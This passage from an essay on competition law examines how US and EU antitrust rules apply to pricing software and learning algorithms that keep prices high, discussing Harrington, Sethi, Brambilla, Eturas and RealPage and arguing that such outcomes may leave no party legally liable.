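| Rivals use the same vendor | Whether clients' prices rise as more firms sign up | End the vendor's contracts with those firms |

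The test for vendors, from later work by Harrington, is whether the prices a vendor recommends depend on how many sellers use it. They should not if the vendor advises each client independently. A vendor that coordinates its clients' prices can keep them higher as more sellers join, because fewer competitors remain to take those clients' customers. A court would still have to rule out other explanations, since landlords might adopt software sooner in cities where demand for housing is growing.

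The proposed remedies for learning programs have weaknesses. Sethi would stop a program from using rivals' past prices but let it respond to current or recent ones. A program can match a rival using only the rival's latest price, so this rule would not affect the matching shop. Prices in simulations have also stayed high when programs had no memory. Changing the reward is more promising. In the two-shop example, an expected penalty of more than 4 a round for collusion would cancel the gain from sharing the high price. But the owner would have to define collusion precisely enough for the program to learn what to avoid.

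Sethi argues more broadly that intent is neither necessary nor sufficient for breaking section 1. It isn't sufficient because managers can admit they hoped rivals would follow a price rise and still have done nothing illegal. To show that it isn't necessary, Sethi relies on cases in which good intentions were no defence. In one, lawyers who represented poor defendants had refused to take new cases until their pay went up. The Supreme Court held that their motives, however altruistic, didn't matter.

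But those lawyers knew they were acting together, and the Court said their "immediate objective" was to raise the price of their services. The case shows that firms can be liable for an agreement they made for good reasons, not that they can make one without anybody knowing. Sethi argues more convincingly that liability would encourage firms to test their software, much as liability for employees encourages them to run compliance programmes. That is a good reason to hold firms responsible for what their programs do, but it doesn't show that the firms agreed to anything.

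### The gap in EU law

"Concerted practice" in EU law is a looser idea than agreement, but it may still be hard to apply to pricing programs that learn independently. *Eturas* shows that firms may need to do very little to take part in one, though the agencies' liability in that case depended on knowing about a message the platform had sent. When two learning programs respond only to each other's prices, there is no message and no person who knows what is going on.

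Brambilla argues that Article 101 may not cover such programs at all, and that if it does, it is unclear whether their conduct would be an agreement or a concerted practice. It is also unclear whether a court would treat the conduct as harmful by its nature, as courts do with ordinary price-fixing, and whether the developer or the user should be liable. Brambilla would interpret the article according to its purpose of protecting competition. Her proposals include making developers or users strictly liable, so that nobody would have to prove what they knew or intended.

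She also proposes rules that would apply before harm occurs, including compulsory audits and limits on how firms design pricing programs. Audits would make it harder for owners to remain ignorant of what their programs do. A manager who has read that the firm's program punishes price cuts can't claim ignorance. Under present law, though, a court might still find no concerted practice if the manager had no contact with the rival.

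### High prices without a wrongdoer

Courts have mostly avoided asking what pricing software wants, and in most of these cases they were right to, because the answer would not have helped decide them. The poster sellers made an agreement, and the travel agencies could have objected to a cap they knew about. Whether RealPage's landlords broke the law would have depended on what they knew and agreed to when they shared their data.

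When the programs learn independently, the same approach can leave customers with a loss that nobody can be held responsible for. Suppose the two shops' programs learn to keep prices high. If the managers find out and leave the programs running, they want the high prices from then on. The judges in *Quoine* were willing to count knowledge gained later, but that would make less difference here, because a manager who knowingly matches a rival's high price has not broken section 1 either.

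Harrington's ban would give those managers a duty to test their programs, and they could be at fault for ignoring it. But the ban applies to programs that reward high prices and punish cuts. Two programs without memory that charge the high price by mistake would pass the test, and their customers would still pay too much. A regulator could require the shops to experiment more, but it would be hard to call the shops price-fixers for missing a chance to make more money by undercutting each other.
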